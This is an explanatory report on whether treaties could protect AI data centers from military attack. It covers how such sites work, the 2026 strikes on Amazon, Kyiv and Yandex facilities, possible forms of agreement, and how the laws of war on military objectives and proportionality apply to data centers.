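# Treaties to restrict military attacks on AI data centers: proposals and precedents

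## Data centers, compute and the kinds of agreement in question

A data center is a building or campus of servers that stores data and runs software. An AI data center is one that companies build mainly to train or run AI models. Banks, government agencies and armies rent capacity in these centers, sometimes in the same building. In 2026 armed forces struck data centers in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia, which raised the question of whether states could agree not to attack them. The main treaties on the conduct of war, the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their additional protocols of 1977, predate commercial cloud computing and do not mention data centers. Anyone proposing an agreement to protect data centers has to reason from what states have promised about other sites, such as dams, nuclear power stations and museums.

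### What a data center contains

The basic unit of a data center is the server, a computer that processes and stores data. Servers sit in racks arranged in long rows. AI servers contain accelerators, which are chips suited to AI calculations, most commonly graphics processing units (GPUs). The International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI* attributes about 60% of a modern data center's electricity use to servers, around 5% to separate storage systems and up to 5% to the networking equipment that moves data between machines. Cooling uses about 7% at efficient large sites and over 30% at less efficient ones. Batteries and backup generators supply power during outages and are otherwise idle.

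AI data centers draw much more power per rack than ordinary ones. An ordinary rack draws about 10 kilowatts, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two meters tall, and its processors draw more than 100 kilowatts. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which releases it outdoors through large cooling units.

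"Compute" means processing power, and also the chips, power supply and buildings that provide it. Companies use it to train models and to run them. In training, a model learns patterns from a vast body of data. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts a recent training run for a leading model at about 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Running the finished model, called inference, takes roughly 10<sup>14</sup> calculations per reply. On those figures, one training run takes as many calculations as a trillion replies.

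Destroying a site that runs models cuts off its users at once, unless the operator has spare accelerators elsewhere, while destroying a site that trains models interrupts no public service but may delay the next model by months. An attacker cannot tell from the building alone which kind of site it is, and many sites may be both. Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more neighboring buildings with AI hardware and a common owner or operator, and notes that companies may use the same site to experiment, to train and to serve customers. Operators can also divide a site among several tenants, often under secret contracts.

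### How a cloud provider spreads its customers

Most organizations that depend on data centers rent from a cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google, rather than own one. The provider spreads the risk of failure over several buildings. AWS groups its data centers into regions, each with at least three "availability zones". Each zone consists of one or more data centers with their own power and cooling. Zones in a region are up to 100 kilometers apart, according to AWS's *Availability Zones*, close enough to synchronize copies of data within a few thousandths of a second. Customers can design their workloads (the tasks or programs that run on the servers) to switch automatically from a failed zone to a healthy one. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in March that AWS had 123 zones in 39 regions.

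AWS designed this arrangement for fires, floods, earthquakes and utility failures, which seldom hit two well-separated sites on the same day. Drones can do so, and in March 2026 the Iranian attack disabled two of the three zones in the company's UAE region. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, explains that the usual recovery plans failed because they relied on most of the region surviving. Customers then had to move their work to another region, which they could do only if they had kept their own remote backups. For some banks, hospitals and public bodies, the move was also illegal, because data residency laws required them to keep their data inside the country.

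The customers who can easily move their cloud work elsewhere are mainly those who have paid for a second region and whose governments let them use it. Losing a data center inconveniences them, but other customers can lose their data.

### Size and cost

The largest known AI data center is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) put its power for computing equipment at 1,246 megawatts and its capital cost at $47.2 billion in late November. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is due to reach 2,064 megawatts at a cost of $78.2 billion. Stargate UAE, an OpenAI site that Iran has threatened by name, began operating on December 1 with 200 megawatts and $7.6 billion of investment.

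These are outside estimates, which Epoch AI bases on satellite images of cooling equipment, permits and company statements. About 80% of its power figures should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It then calculates cost from power at a flat rate, so any error in the power estimate carries over into the cost. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives that rate as $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power ($26 billion for servers and networking, and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works). The trend is clearer than any single figure. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

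### Why the sites are hard to defend and to replace

A campus of this kind cannot move and is difficult to conceal. Epoch AI's analysts can tell a data center from a warehouse in a satellite photograph by its outdoor cooling units, the backup generators along its walls and the electrical substation nearby. However, Amazon's standard building shows no obvious fans, and Epoch AI thinks its database covers only about 46% of the world's AI compute. Small sites can escape notice, but not those that cost tens of billions of dollars.

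Data centers were not designed with war in mind. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), observes that the big operators are good at cybersecurity and at planning for natural disasters, but that their commercial premises, often the size of a small city, are extremely costly to secure against physical attack. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, point out that data centers depend on local power, water and data lines, all of which an enemy can also target. An attacker may therefore not need to hit the servers. An agreement that protected the building but didn't mention the substation beside it would leave an easy way to put the building out of action.

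Replacing a destroyed data center is slow, and the chips are harder to replace than the buildings. Companies now take a large site from empty land to operation in under two years, and xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days. But AI accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply in quantity. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), all three had effectively sold out by May, and the shortage is likely to last through 2027. An operator that lost its GPUs would have to wait for replacements along with other buyers. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that the supply of transformers and gas turbines has tightened too.

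In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Connor Martin notes that the supercomputers at the Yandex sites Ukraine hit in October 2026 ran on Nvidia A100 chips, American designs that Russia will struggle to replace. A large American cloud company could recover from the same physical damage by spending money and time. When chips are scarce, states that own data centers have a reason to want them protected, and their enemies have a reason to refuse.

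### Forms an agreement could take

Cloud computing makes it harder to determine which states would have to sign an agreement. UNIDIR notes that the servers supporting a country's military capabilities may be in neutral states, so an enemy trying to cut them off could feel compelled to strike far from the fighting. In the Gulf, Iran hit an American company's property in the UAE and Bahrain. An agreement between two belligerents that covered only their own territory would not have protected that property.

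A *multilateral treaty* is open to many states and binds those that consent to it, usually by ratifying it. Under Article 26 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty in force binds its parties, which must perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a party cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to do so. Neither article provides for enforcement, so the other parties must decide how to respond to a breach. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) published a proposal for a global treaty of this kind to protect critical infrastructure from cyber attack. It acknowledged that governments might resist binding prohibitions and was more hopeful about positive duties to improve security.

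A *protocol* is a treaty that states add to an earlier one, and it can use the earlier treaty's definitions, institutions and procedures. It binds only the states that accept it, so a state can belong to the earlier treaty without being bound by the protocol. Additional Protocol I of 1977, which sets the main rules on what armies may attack in wars between states, is a protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has ratified the conventions but has only signed the protocol.

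Two states can also conclude a *bilateral non-attack agreement*, a promise not to attack listed or defined facilities in each other's territory. India and Pakistan signed one covering nuclear facilities in 1988. Such an agreement is as legally binding as a larger treaty, but it does not bind third countries. Its practical advantage is that only two governments have to agree, and each has facilities the other could destroy.

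A *truce* within one war is looser. The belligerents agree to stop all attacks or attacks of a certain kind, perhaps for a few weeks. They sometimes use a mediator and sometimes sign nothing, and one party may be an armed group rather than a state. The Vienna Convention applies only to written agreements between states, but under Article 3 (UNIDO's copy of the *Vienna Convention on law of treaties*, 2010), falling outside it for either reason does not strip an agreement of its legal force. It is often unclear whether the parties meant to bind themselves. In practice, each side relies mainly on being able to resume attacks if the other does.

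A *political commitment* is a public undertaking that is not legally binding. In June 2026, *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) presented a definition from the drafting committee of the International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law. The definition covers any written agreement between states or international organizations that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. The words "as such" allow for indirect effects. For example, several members of the committee pointed out that a non-binding agreement can count as later practice when lawyers interpret a treaty. States might therefore use a declaration on data centers to record how they interpret the existing laws of war, without amending them. A document's title does not show whether it is binding, since some governments call their treaties "agreements"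 and others use the same word for non-binding texts.

### Three different promises

Public discussion of "protecting" or "controlling" AI data centers tends to conflate three kinds of commitment that bind different people and can conflict with one another.

One kind of agreement is a promise *not to attack data centers*. It restrains the other side's armed forces. Breaches are comparatively easy to detect because physical damage is visible, although it may be harder to establish who sent a drone or whether a power failure was sabotage.

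Another kind of agreement is a promise *not to use data centers for military purposes*. It would bind the army that rents the servers, the company that rents them out and the state where they are located. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) argues that armed forces make civilian infrastructure a more likely target when they put their data and models in the commercial cloud. The laws of war allow attacks on an object that contributes effectively to military action if destroying it offers a definite military advantage, so a data center used by the military can lose its protection. UNIDIR treats it as an open question whether states must physically separate civilian data centers from military ones. Separation would be expensive, and the institute also considers commercial providers the only ones now able to manage computing on the scale that modern armies want.

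These two promises are hard to negotiate separately. If a non-attack agreement makes an exception for sites with a military use, it adds little to existing law, and the attacker will judge whether the exception applies. If it makes no exception, it requires a state at war to spare a building that may be helping to aim missiles at that state. States can resolve this by trading one promise for the other, so that sites are spared if they carry no military work. But outsiders usually can't see whose workloads a site is running. After the Gulf strikes, UNIDIR found no public information on whether the damaged data centers had been supporting military operations.

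The remaining promise is *to limit the AI that companies build in data centers*, which would apply in peacetime as well as in war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a detailed proposal for a coalition led by the United States and China to cap the number of calculations used to train a model, and to verify the cap by tracking AI chips and checking their use. Such a limit is separate from a ban on attacking data centers, and a country could accept either one without the other.

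The two aims can even conflict. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, part of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty against superintelligence, would gather chips into declared facilities so that inspectors could monitor them. According to the accompanying commentary, another benefit is that other parties could more easily destroy the chips if a country persisted in violating the treaty. The same conflict arises with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the idea that rivals deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. For supporters of such approaches, a ban on attacking data centers would leave a gap in enforcement.

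Whether a treaty could protect AI data centers therefore depends on whether states have ever made each of the three promises about comparable objects, in what legal form, and whether they kept it once doing so put them at a disadvantage. It also depends on whether data centers, with their shared tenants and concealed workloads, are similar enough to those objects for the precedent to apply.

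## The 2026 strikes on data centers in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia

In 2026 data centers became regular targets in two wars. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), by the Conflict and Environment Observatory, a British charity, cites a conservative estimate of 27 attacks by October 17, and more followed. The attacks began in March, when Iran struck Amazon's sites in the Gulf. Russia attacked data centers in Kyiv in September, and in October Ukraine hit those of Yandex, which runs much of Russia's internet search, cloud computing and online services.

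### Amazon's sites in the UAE and Bahrain

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in late February, and Iran retaliated against American bases and civilian infrastructure across the region. On March 1, AWS customers in the Gulf started reporting outages. 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* reproduced the company's first notice, which said, without mentioning an attack, that "objects" had struck a data center in the UAE at about 4:30 p.m. local time, "creating sparks and fire". The notice said firefighters had shut off the mains power and the generators.

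Late the next day AWS acknowledged that drones had "directly struck" two of its UAE data centers, and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third site, in Bahrain. AWS said the strikes weakened the buildings and interrupted their power, and that water used to fight the fires caused further damage (Associated Press, in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services*, 2026). The company expected a long recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) also lists government bodies among the affected customers.

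Iran said it had deliberately attacked Amazon's data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. According to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026), the Fars News Agency said on Telegram that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to find out its role in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities". The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the branch of Iran's armed forces that launched the drones, also claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. The Fars statement does not fit the damage well, because Bahrain is the only place where the drone missed the building. But two direct hits on separate Amazon data centers are unlikely to be an accident.

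Iran then widened its list of targets. On March 11 the Tasnim News Agency, which The Intercept calls quasi-official, listed dozens of facilities in the region as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure", including Microsoft and Google data centers. About three weeks later the IRGC threatened Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Apple and other American technology companies by name. It struck Amazon in Bahrain again the next day, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. The Modern War Institute says Iran declared eighteen companies legitimate targets, including Meta and Oracle, though it dates the declaration after the April attacks.

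### Claims and confirmations

Bahrain's Interior Ministry confirmed the April strike in outline, saying that civil defense crews were putting out a fire at a company's facility, according to UNN's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain*. The IRGC said it had destroyed the data center. A second availability zone in Bahrain failed that month, taking the whole AWS region offline.

Other Iranian claims are harder to believe. The IRGC said in April that it had hit an Oracle data center in Dubai. The Modern War Institute treats the damage as fact, but the UAE government rejected the claim, according to a headline in Ground News' *IRGC Claims New Strikes on Amazon Data Centers in Bahrain and Dubai*. On July 21 the IRGC announced that several cruise missiles had "destroyed" Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. Kamiar (2026), in *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main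 data hub in Bahrain*, found no response from Bahraini, American or Amazon officials, and the AWS status page didn't confirm a strike either. The lack of a status update is weak evidence against a strike, because the Bahrain region had been offline since April and a new hit would have caused no new outage for customers to notice. NDTV's *Iran Claims It Attacked Amazon Data Centre In Bahrain* reports that the IRGC claimed another attack on a Friday in July, on what it called an intelligence data center linked to US military operations.

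Iran's reasons also changed from one strike to the next. In March it cited the military role of the sites. In April, the IRGC presented the strike as one of seven on American and Israeli-linked sites in retaliation for assassinations, according to Ynet's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. The July 21 attack was a reply to American strikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant at Darkhovin in southwestern Iran, according to W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). A promise to keep military workloads out of Gulf data centers might satisfy Iran if those workloads were its only objection, but it would not remove the motive for the April and July strikes, when Iran wanted a valuable target for retaliation.

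### Lost data, revised plans and new threats

On September 15, six months after the first strikes, AWS told customers that some of their data was gone. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that AWS could not restore any data stored only in one of the three UAE availability zones and was still working on the other two. It also could not restore any data stored only in Bahrain, where damage across several zones exceeded what AWS had designed its backups to withstand.

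Most customers had already resumed operations in other regions using backups or copies they could still reach, according to the AWS statement in Haranas's *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). AWS said it was replacing equipment in the UAE and would report on progress "in the coming months", but customers in Bahrain would not get an update until early 2027. The company did not say how many customers lost data permanently.

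The attacks also affected plans for AI data centers that Iran had threatened but not hit. Developers first planned Stargate UAE as a ten-square-mile campus. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Reuters reported on September 11 that the UAE was revising the plan because of the Iranian attacks. The country was considering underground data centers, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The project still opened its first part in December. Insuring property in the Gulf has also become more expensive. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that AWS, Microsoft, Oracle or Google can reasonably assure customers that such disruptions won't recur.

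Iran renewed its threats in October, when talks to end the war were stalling. A memorandum of understanding that the United States and Iran signed in June had collapsed within days. Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, called the latest American response to Iran's terms "insufficient" and warned that Iran would attack the region's data centers, AI sites and cables if heavy fighting resumed, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). *Inside America's $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, described the targets as *American* data centers, AI facilities and undersea cables. By October 23 the threat covered oil infrastructure, cables, data centers and AI facilities in seven Gulf countries, according to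 the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Иран пригрозил ударами по дата-центрам в Персидском заливе* (2026).

All these threats were conditional on renewed American and Israeli attacks. Iran was using the threat of strikes on data centers as a deterrent, which a government gives up only in return for something. The host countries and the company that owns the servers would benefit most from a ban on such strikes, but the attacks Iran wants to prevent would come from the United States and Israel.

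### Russia's strikes on Kyiv

Russia stepped up its attacks on Ukrainian data centers and telecommunications in mid-September. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine's digital infrastructure*, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, interpreted the campaign as a search for "alternative defeat mechanisms" after battlefield setbacks, meant to weaken Ukraine's economy.

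Drones hit several facilities in Kyiv on September 23, and about 100,000 households in and around the capital had internet problems. Antoniuk's *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers* (2026) reports that the damage varied by provider. Utels lost power at a data center that held its core network equipment, but restored service to most customers within about two hours. Pautina temporarily lost service on nearly half its network. Crazy Network reported a strike on a central exchange for internet traffic, with outages as far away as Vinnytsia and the Khmelnytskyi region. CircleID's *Russian Attack Disrupts Internet and Digital Services Across Kyiv* reports that the attack also disrupted web hosting and court services.

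Russia struck again overnight and damaged equipment belonging to the hosting companies CityHost and MiroHost, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia strikes data centers again with Kyiv facing internet outages*. On September 25 it hit an office building that housed a Datagroup data center, and on September 26 it hit an office building that housed a Cosmonova data center. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a 'mandatory digital detox'* (2026) reports that Datagroup kept all its services running from backup sites, but Cosmonova had to shut its data center down and several television channels went off the air.

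These buildings were in cities, with people in and around them. The September 25 attack on Kyiv's Solomianskyi district killed at least three people and injured seven, including a child, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access*. *Russia strikes at heart of Ukraine's digital economy* (Sauer, 2026) reports that, as winter approached, officials also worried about what further strikes could do to the networks behind banks, payments and public services.

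### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex and Sberbank

President Volodymyr Zelensky threatened to hit Russian data centers in return. On the night of October 7–8, drones set fire to a Yandex data center in Sasovo, in the Ryazan region southeast of Moscow. No one was hurt, but Yandex had to shut the site down. According to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company's supercomputers* (2026), the site held two of the three machines on which Yandex trained its AI models.

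Antoniuk's *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (2026), an early report on the disruption, cites the monitoring group NetBlocks, which found that connectivity on Yandex's network fell to around 70% of normal. Yandex moved workloads to its other data centers, but warned customers that they might be unable to create new cloud resources and advised them to move their own work elsewhere. Its file storage and document services had problems, and several Russian websites became unreachable.

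The spare capacity soon shrank. On October 9 drones disabled several modules of Yandex's data center in Kaluga, and the company's shares fell about 4%, according to Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex's data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026). Yandex had previously called Kaluga its most powerful site in Russia, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* (2026). On October 11 drones struck a third site, in the Vladimir region, and it shut down completely. Yandex said that its remaining infrastructure was unstable and that its cloud platform was operating "in emergency mode". Antoniuk's *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (2026) counts six Yandex data centers in Russia, while her earlier article counted five. By either count, Ukraine had hit at least half of them in four days.

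The outages also affected people who did not deal directly with a cloud company. Russians had difficulty sending email, making payments, receiving deliveries and finding their way around cities. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the loss of the supercomputers to set back Russian AI work but have little effect on the global AI race, since Russia is already years behind the United States and China.

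The following week, Ukraine hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. On October 16, drones again targeted the Vladimir site, about 500 kilometers from the Ukrainian border. Russia's Digital Development Ministry responded by proposing that companies build data centers underground, camouflage them and equip them with anti-drone defenses.

On November 2, President Vladimir Putin signed a decree that requires Russian data centers to reserve 10% of their capacity for the state. A new government commission can claim the reserve, and operators must make it available within 24 hours (Hyatt 2026, *Putin orders Russian data centers to reserve capacity*). The decree should help the state keep its systems running after a strike. It also makes private data centers harder to distinguish from government ones, because any of them might be doing state work. If Russia promised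 to keep some sites purely civilian, it would now have to exempt them from the decree, and Ukraine would need a way to check that Russia was keeping the promise.

### Whether the March attack was the first

Fortune reported on March 9 that the attack on Amazon was believed to be the first deliberate air strike on data centers. The Intercept made the narrower claim that *private-sector* data centers had come under deliberate attack for the first time.

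The 2026 strikes were probably not the first military attacks on data centers. CEOBS notes that, in June 2022, Microsoft reported that Ukrainian government data centers had been among the first targets of Russian cruise missiles after the invasion. CEOBS treats 2026 as the year such attacks became a recognized front in warfare, which is a claim about their frequency and prominence, not about when they began.

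The 2022 strikes don't contradict The Intercept, since those sites belonged to a government. Even so, "first in military history" is hard to establish. Armies have long bombed telephone exchanges and office buildings, some of which presumably contained private servers, and attackers rarely say which part of a building they meant to destroy. It is safer to say that the March strikes were the first widely reported case of a state deliberately striking a major commercial cloud provider's data centers and giving the data centers' role as the reason.

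### What is known about military use

The US military runs some of its work on AWS, including its use of Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence functions. Nobody has shown publicly that the military ran any of this work in the data centers Iran hit, or that the strikes disrupted it. AWS declined to comment on the Iranian claim.

The way cloud companies organize military work does not show whether a particular data center serves armed forces. According to The Intercept, Microsoft and Amazon run separate cloud regions that only the Pentagon may use. Microsoft's are in Iowa and Virginia, while Amazon keeps the locations of its regions secret. A commercial region in Bahrain is therefore unlikely to hold classified American data. But Google says that the Pentagon uses both its ordinary public cloud and isolated networks, depending on how sensitive the data is, so armed forces sometimes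 share servers with civilians. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that even providers may not be able to tell what their infrastructure is being used for.

Russia's Defense Ministry said on September 27 that it had struck data centers in Kyiv run by Omega Telecom and Kyivstar because they supplied high-speed internet to the Ukrainian armed forces, according to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026). The ministry offered no evidence in that statement. The claim may well be true, but it would be true of almost any large telecommunications company in a country at war, so it does little to distinguish these buildings from others in the city. The outages at households, courts and television stations are better documented than any military effect.

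*Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* (The Insider, 2026) reports that the Sasovo data center stands inside the Sasta machine-tool plant. The factory itself may have been a target, but that cannot explain why three Yandex sites were hit in four days, and Ukraine publicly justified the strikes as retaliation rather than by citing military use. The Sberbank data center was unfinished and presumably had no workloads, so Ukraine could have expected hitting it to deny Russia future capacity, but not to interrupt anything Russian forces were doing at the time. Whether any of these strikes was lawful depends partly on such facts, which the operators and the armies have reasons to keep secret.

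### How officials responded

Bahrain's Interior Ministry attributed the April fire to "Iranian aggression". The Russian Defense Ministry joked that its strikes had forced Ukrainian soldiers into a "digital detox". Zelensky didn't claim the Yandex strikes outright, but said, "We always respond in mirror-like fashion," according to Kanchwala's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. He later suggested that the attacks had reduced Russian bot activity on social media, but others soon disputed this.

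None of these statements proposed a rule against attacking data centers. Zelensky's came closest to implying one, since a government that retaliates in kind might stop when its enemy stops. Russia and Ukraine have each known since October that the other can strike its data centers, so both have something to gain from mutual restraint. The UAE and Bahrain can't offer Iran a similar bargain unless the United States and Israel take part.

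A UN adviser argued in Euronews' *Data centres are the new front line* (2026) that the Ukrainian drone strikes were a reason for Europe to slow down its program of "AI factories", the publicly backed computing centers it is building for AI, and to rethink where to put them. The next day someone tried to set fire to a data center in Vilnius, the capital of Lithuania. CEOBS notes claims that Russia commissioned the attack, and thinks the more likely target was equipment for Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukraine's army relies on. Lithuania is not at war, so a rule that applied only between belligerents would not have covered the building.

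## When the laws of war allow a strike on a data center

Iran and Russia each justified strikes on data centers by saying that the sites helped enemy forces. The laws of war can allow a strike for that reason if the claim is true of the particular site and the attacker had good grounds for believing it before firing. The rules on conducting attacks apply equally to the side that started the war and the side that was attacked. Most of the relevant rules are in four articles of Additional Protocol I. Article 52 defines what armies may attack, Article 51 limits the civilian harm they may cause, Article 57 lists the precautions an attacker must take, and Article 58 requires the defender to keep civilian objects apart from military ones.

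### Which rules bind which states

Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. Iran, Israel and the United States are not, so for them lawyers turn to customary law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and regard them as obligatory. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has published a study that numbers these rules. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, by the lawyers Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, applies four of them to the Gulf strikes: the ban on attacking civilian objects (rule 7), proportionality (rule 14), the attacker's precautions (rule 15) and the defender's precautions (rule 22). In its *Law of War Manual*, the US Department of Defense accepts the protocol's definition of a military objective.

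The difference between treaty and custom matters more for reprisals, which are otherwise unlawful attacks meant to make an enemy stop its own violations. Article 52 forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Ukraine therefore cannot justify attacking a purely civilian Yandex site on the ground that Russia hit Ukrainian data centers first, though it may attack any site that is itself a military objective. The United States disputes that custom contains the same ban. In Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, Schmitt replies that custom still requires a state to warn its enemy and exhaust other means first, and to retaliate only against the state responsible. He concludes that Iran cannot answer American violations by attacking Kuwait. By the same reasoning, Iran could not justify its claimed July strike on Bahrain as a reply to American strikes on Darkhovin.

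### The two-part test

Under Article 52(2), a data center is a military objective only if it meets two conditions at the time of the attack. It must contribute effectively to military action by its "nature, location, purpose or use", and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage. A site that fails either condition is a civilian object, which armies may not attack. The law has no separate category for "dual-use" objects, which serve both civilian and military purposes.

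Whether a data center meets the first condition usually depends on its present use or its purpose, meaning its intended future use. It will rarely qualify by its nature, which covers things like warplanes, or by its location, unless it stands somewhere like a military base. According to Klonowska and Schmitt, a site contributes effectively if it processes military intelligence, supports the planning of operations or runs military AI, but not if it only stores personnel files on park rangers employed by the US Army Corps of Engineers. The threshold is fairly low, but a contract between an army and a cloud company is not enough, because the site itself must be serving the military or be certain to do so.

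The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), by Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu of the US Military Academy, is more permissive about future use. They argue that a contract for military use can be enough to show what an enemy intends, and that privately owned computers with exceptional processing power might qualify as military objectives because an army could turn to them. Schmitt requires reliable evidence that the enemy will use the object, and rules out "mere capacity for conversion". The dispute is especially important for AI data centers because companies build them to provide exceptional processing power. Under Alcala and Nasu's approach, Ukraine might be able to cite Russia's decree reserving 10% of data center capacity for the state as evidence of intended military use. Schmitt's approach would require evidence that Russia meant to give a particular site's share to its armed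 forces.

Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept that whether a data center is a lawful target depends on the facts at the time of the strike. Having trained a military model in the past does not by itself make a site a target. Discussing an Amazon data center in Indiana that Anthropic used to build Claude, Kalpouzos said the site could become a target if engineers there were currently fine-tuning a model for use in military operations. A data center could therefore become a military objective during one training run and return to civilian status afterwards, if the attacker had no good reason to expect more military work.

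The second condition requires a concrete military advantage. Schmitt excludes political, economic and psychological gains, such as pushing a government toward negotiations. He acknowledges one contrary precedent from the Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission, which ruled on violations in the two countries' 1998–2000 war. The commission described effective pressure to end a war as an evident military advantage.

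The United States reads the first condition broadly, to include objects that contribute to an enemy's "war-sustaining" capability, such as oil exports that pay for the war. Most states and commentators reject this reading because almost any productive business helps a country pay for a war. Under the US reading, an attacker could argue that a data center is a target because it processes payments for a major exporter or earns large sums from foreign customers, whereas the majority reading would require a closer connection to military action.

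An attacker must also apply the test to each object separately. Ukraine cannot classify "Yandex" or "Russian cloud computing" as a military objective and then attack every building that belongs to it, and Russia cannot treat the whole Ukrainian telecommunications industry as one target. Under the prevailing view, an attacker in doubt about a site must presume it is civilian. No rule sets how certain the attacker must be. Klonowska and Schmitt think the required certainty depends on the context, including the value of the target and how many civilians would suffer if the attacker were wrong.

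### Whether a small military share makes the whole site a target

The share of a building that the military uses does not affect whether the building meets the definition of a military objective. In Schmitt's example, a power plant that supplies a command post contributes effectively to military action even if nearly all its electricity goes to civilians. On a campus with several separate buildings, however, only those with a military use can be targets.

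Most lawyers treat an entire building as a military objective once any part of it qualifies as one. Schmitt supports a minority view that if the attacker can identify and precisely hit only the military part, the rest remains civilian. Alcala and Nasu argue that a data center consists of several objects, so an attacker must separately assess the building and its support systems, the servers and network equipment, and the data and applications.

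A related dispute is whether an attacker must count damage to the civilian parts of a building that has become a target when it weighs the harm from a strike. The United States and Israel hold that it need not if it cannot hit one part of the building without damaging the rest. The ICRC holds that it must. For a data center, this may matter more than whether the whole building is a target, because the civilian servers are often most of what a strike would destroy. Under both views, the civilians inside remain protected. UNIDIR also asks whether engineers who keep a dual-use site running could lose that protection by directly participating in hostilities.

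### Whether backups reduce the military advantage

Cloud companies copy data and software across several sites, so destroying one site may barely affect an army. Alcala and Nasu conclude that destroying a server may offer no definite advantage if the same information is stored elsewhere, in which case the server is not a military objective. UNIDIR instead holds that an attacker must assess the advantage independently of any backups. Klonowska and Schmitt argue that a strike on one copy still offers a definite advantage, but a small one, so it justifies less civilian harm.

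The intermediate position is the most convincing. Ignoring backups would let an attacker claim the full military advantage of disabling a system that would be running again elsewhere within minutes. But if a backup always removed the advantage, an army could protect every site by keeping a spare, and its enemy could never lawfully begin to destroy the network. To be consistent, an attacker that assumes hospitals can switch to another site should also ask whether the military can. The UAE outages in March showed that neither assumption is safe when several sites can fail at once.

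### Which civilian harm counts

Article 51 prohibits an attack on a military objective if the attacker expects it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be "excessive" compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage. The article gives no ratio. The test depends on what a commander could expect before the attack, so an unusually lucky or destructive result does not by itself make the attack lawful or unlawful.

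The attacker must count foreseeable indirect harm as well as damage from the blast. If patients would die because a strike cut off a hospital's systems, those deaths count under every view of the law. Inconvenience does not count. Klonowska and Schmitt say that an attacker could disregard people in Dubai losing access to their bank accounts, unless the outage eventually caused physical harm, such as severe hunger. They consider it unsettled whether a system's loss of function can count when no physical harm follows.

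In *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, an article on the law blog Opinio Juris, Moffet and Travers give more weight to these indirect effects. They note that data centers may run software for transport, electricity and desalination, and argue that a strike could break the separate rule protecting objects indispensable to civilian survival. Lawyers have traditionally applied that rule to supplies such as food and water, so applying it to a server building would extend it considerably. Even if the rule does not cover data centers, the attacker would still have to count illness and death from a foreseeable water failure as civilian harm.

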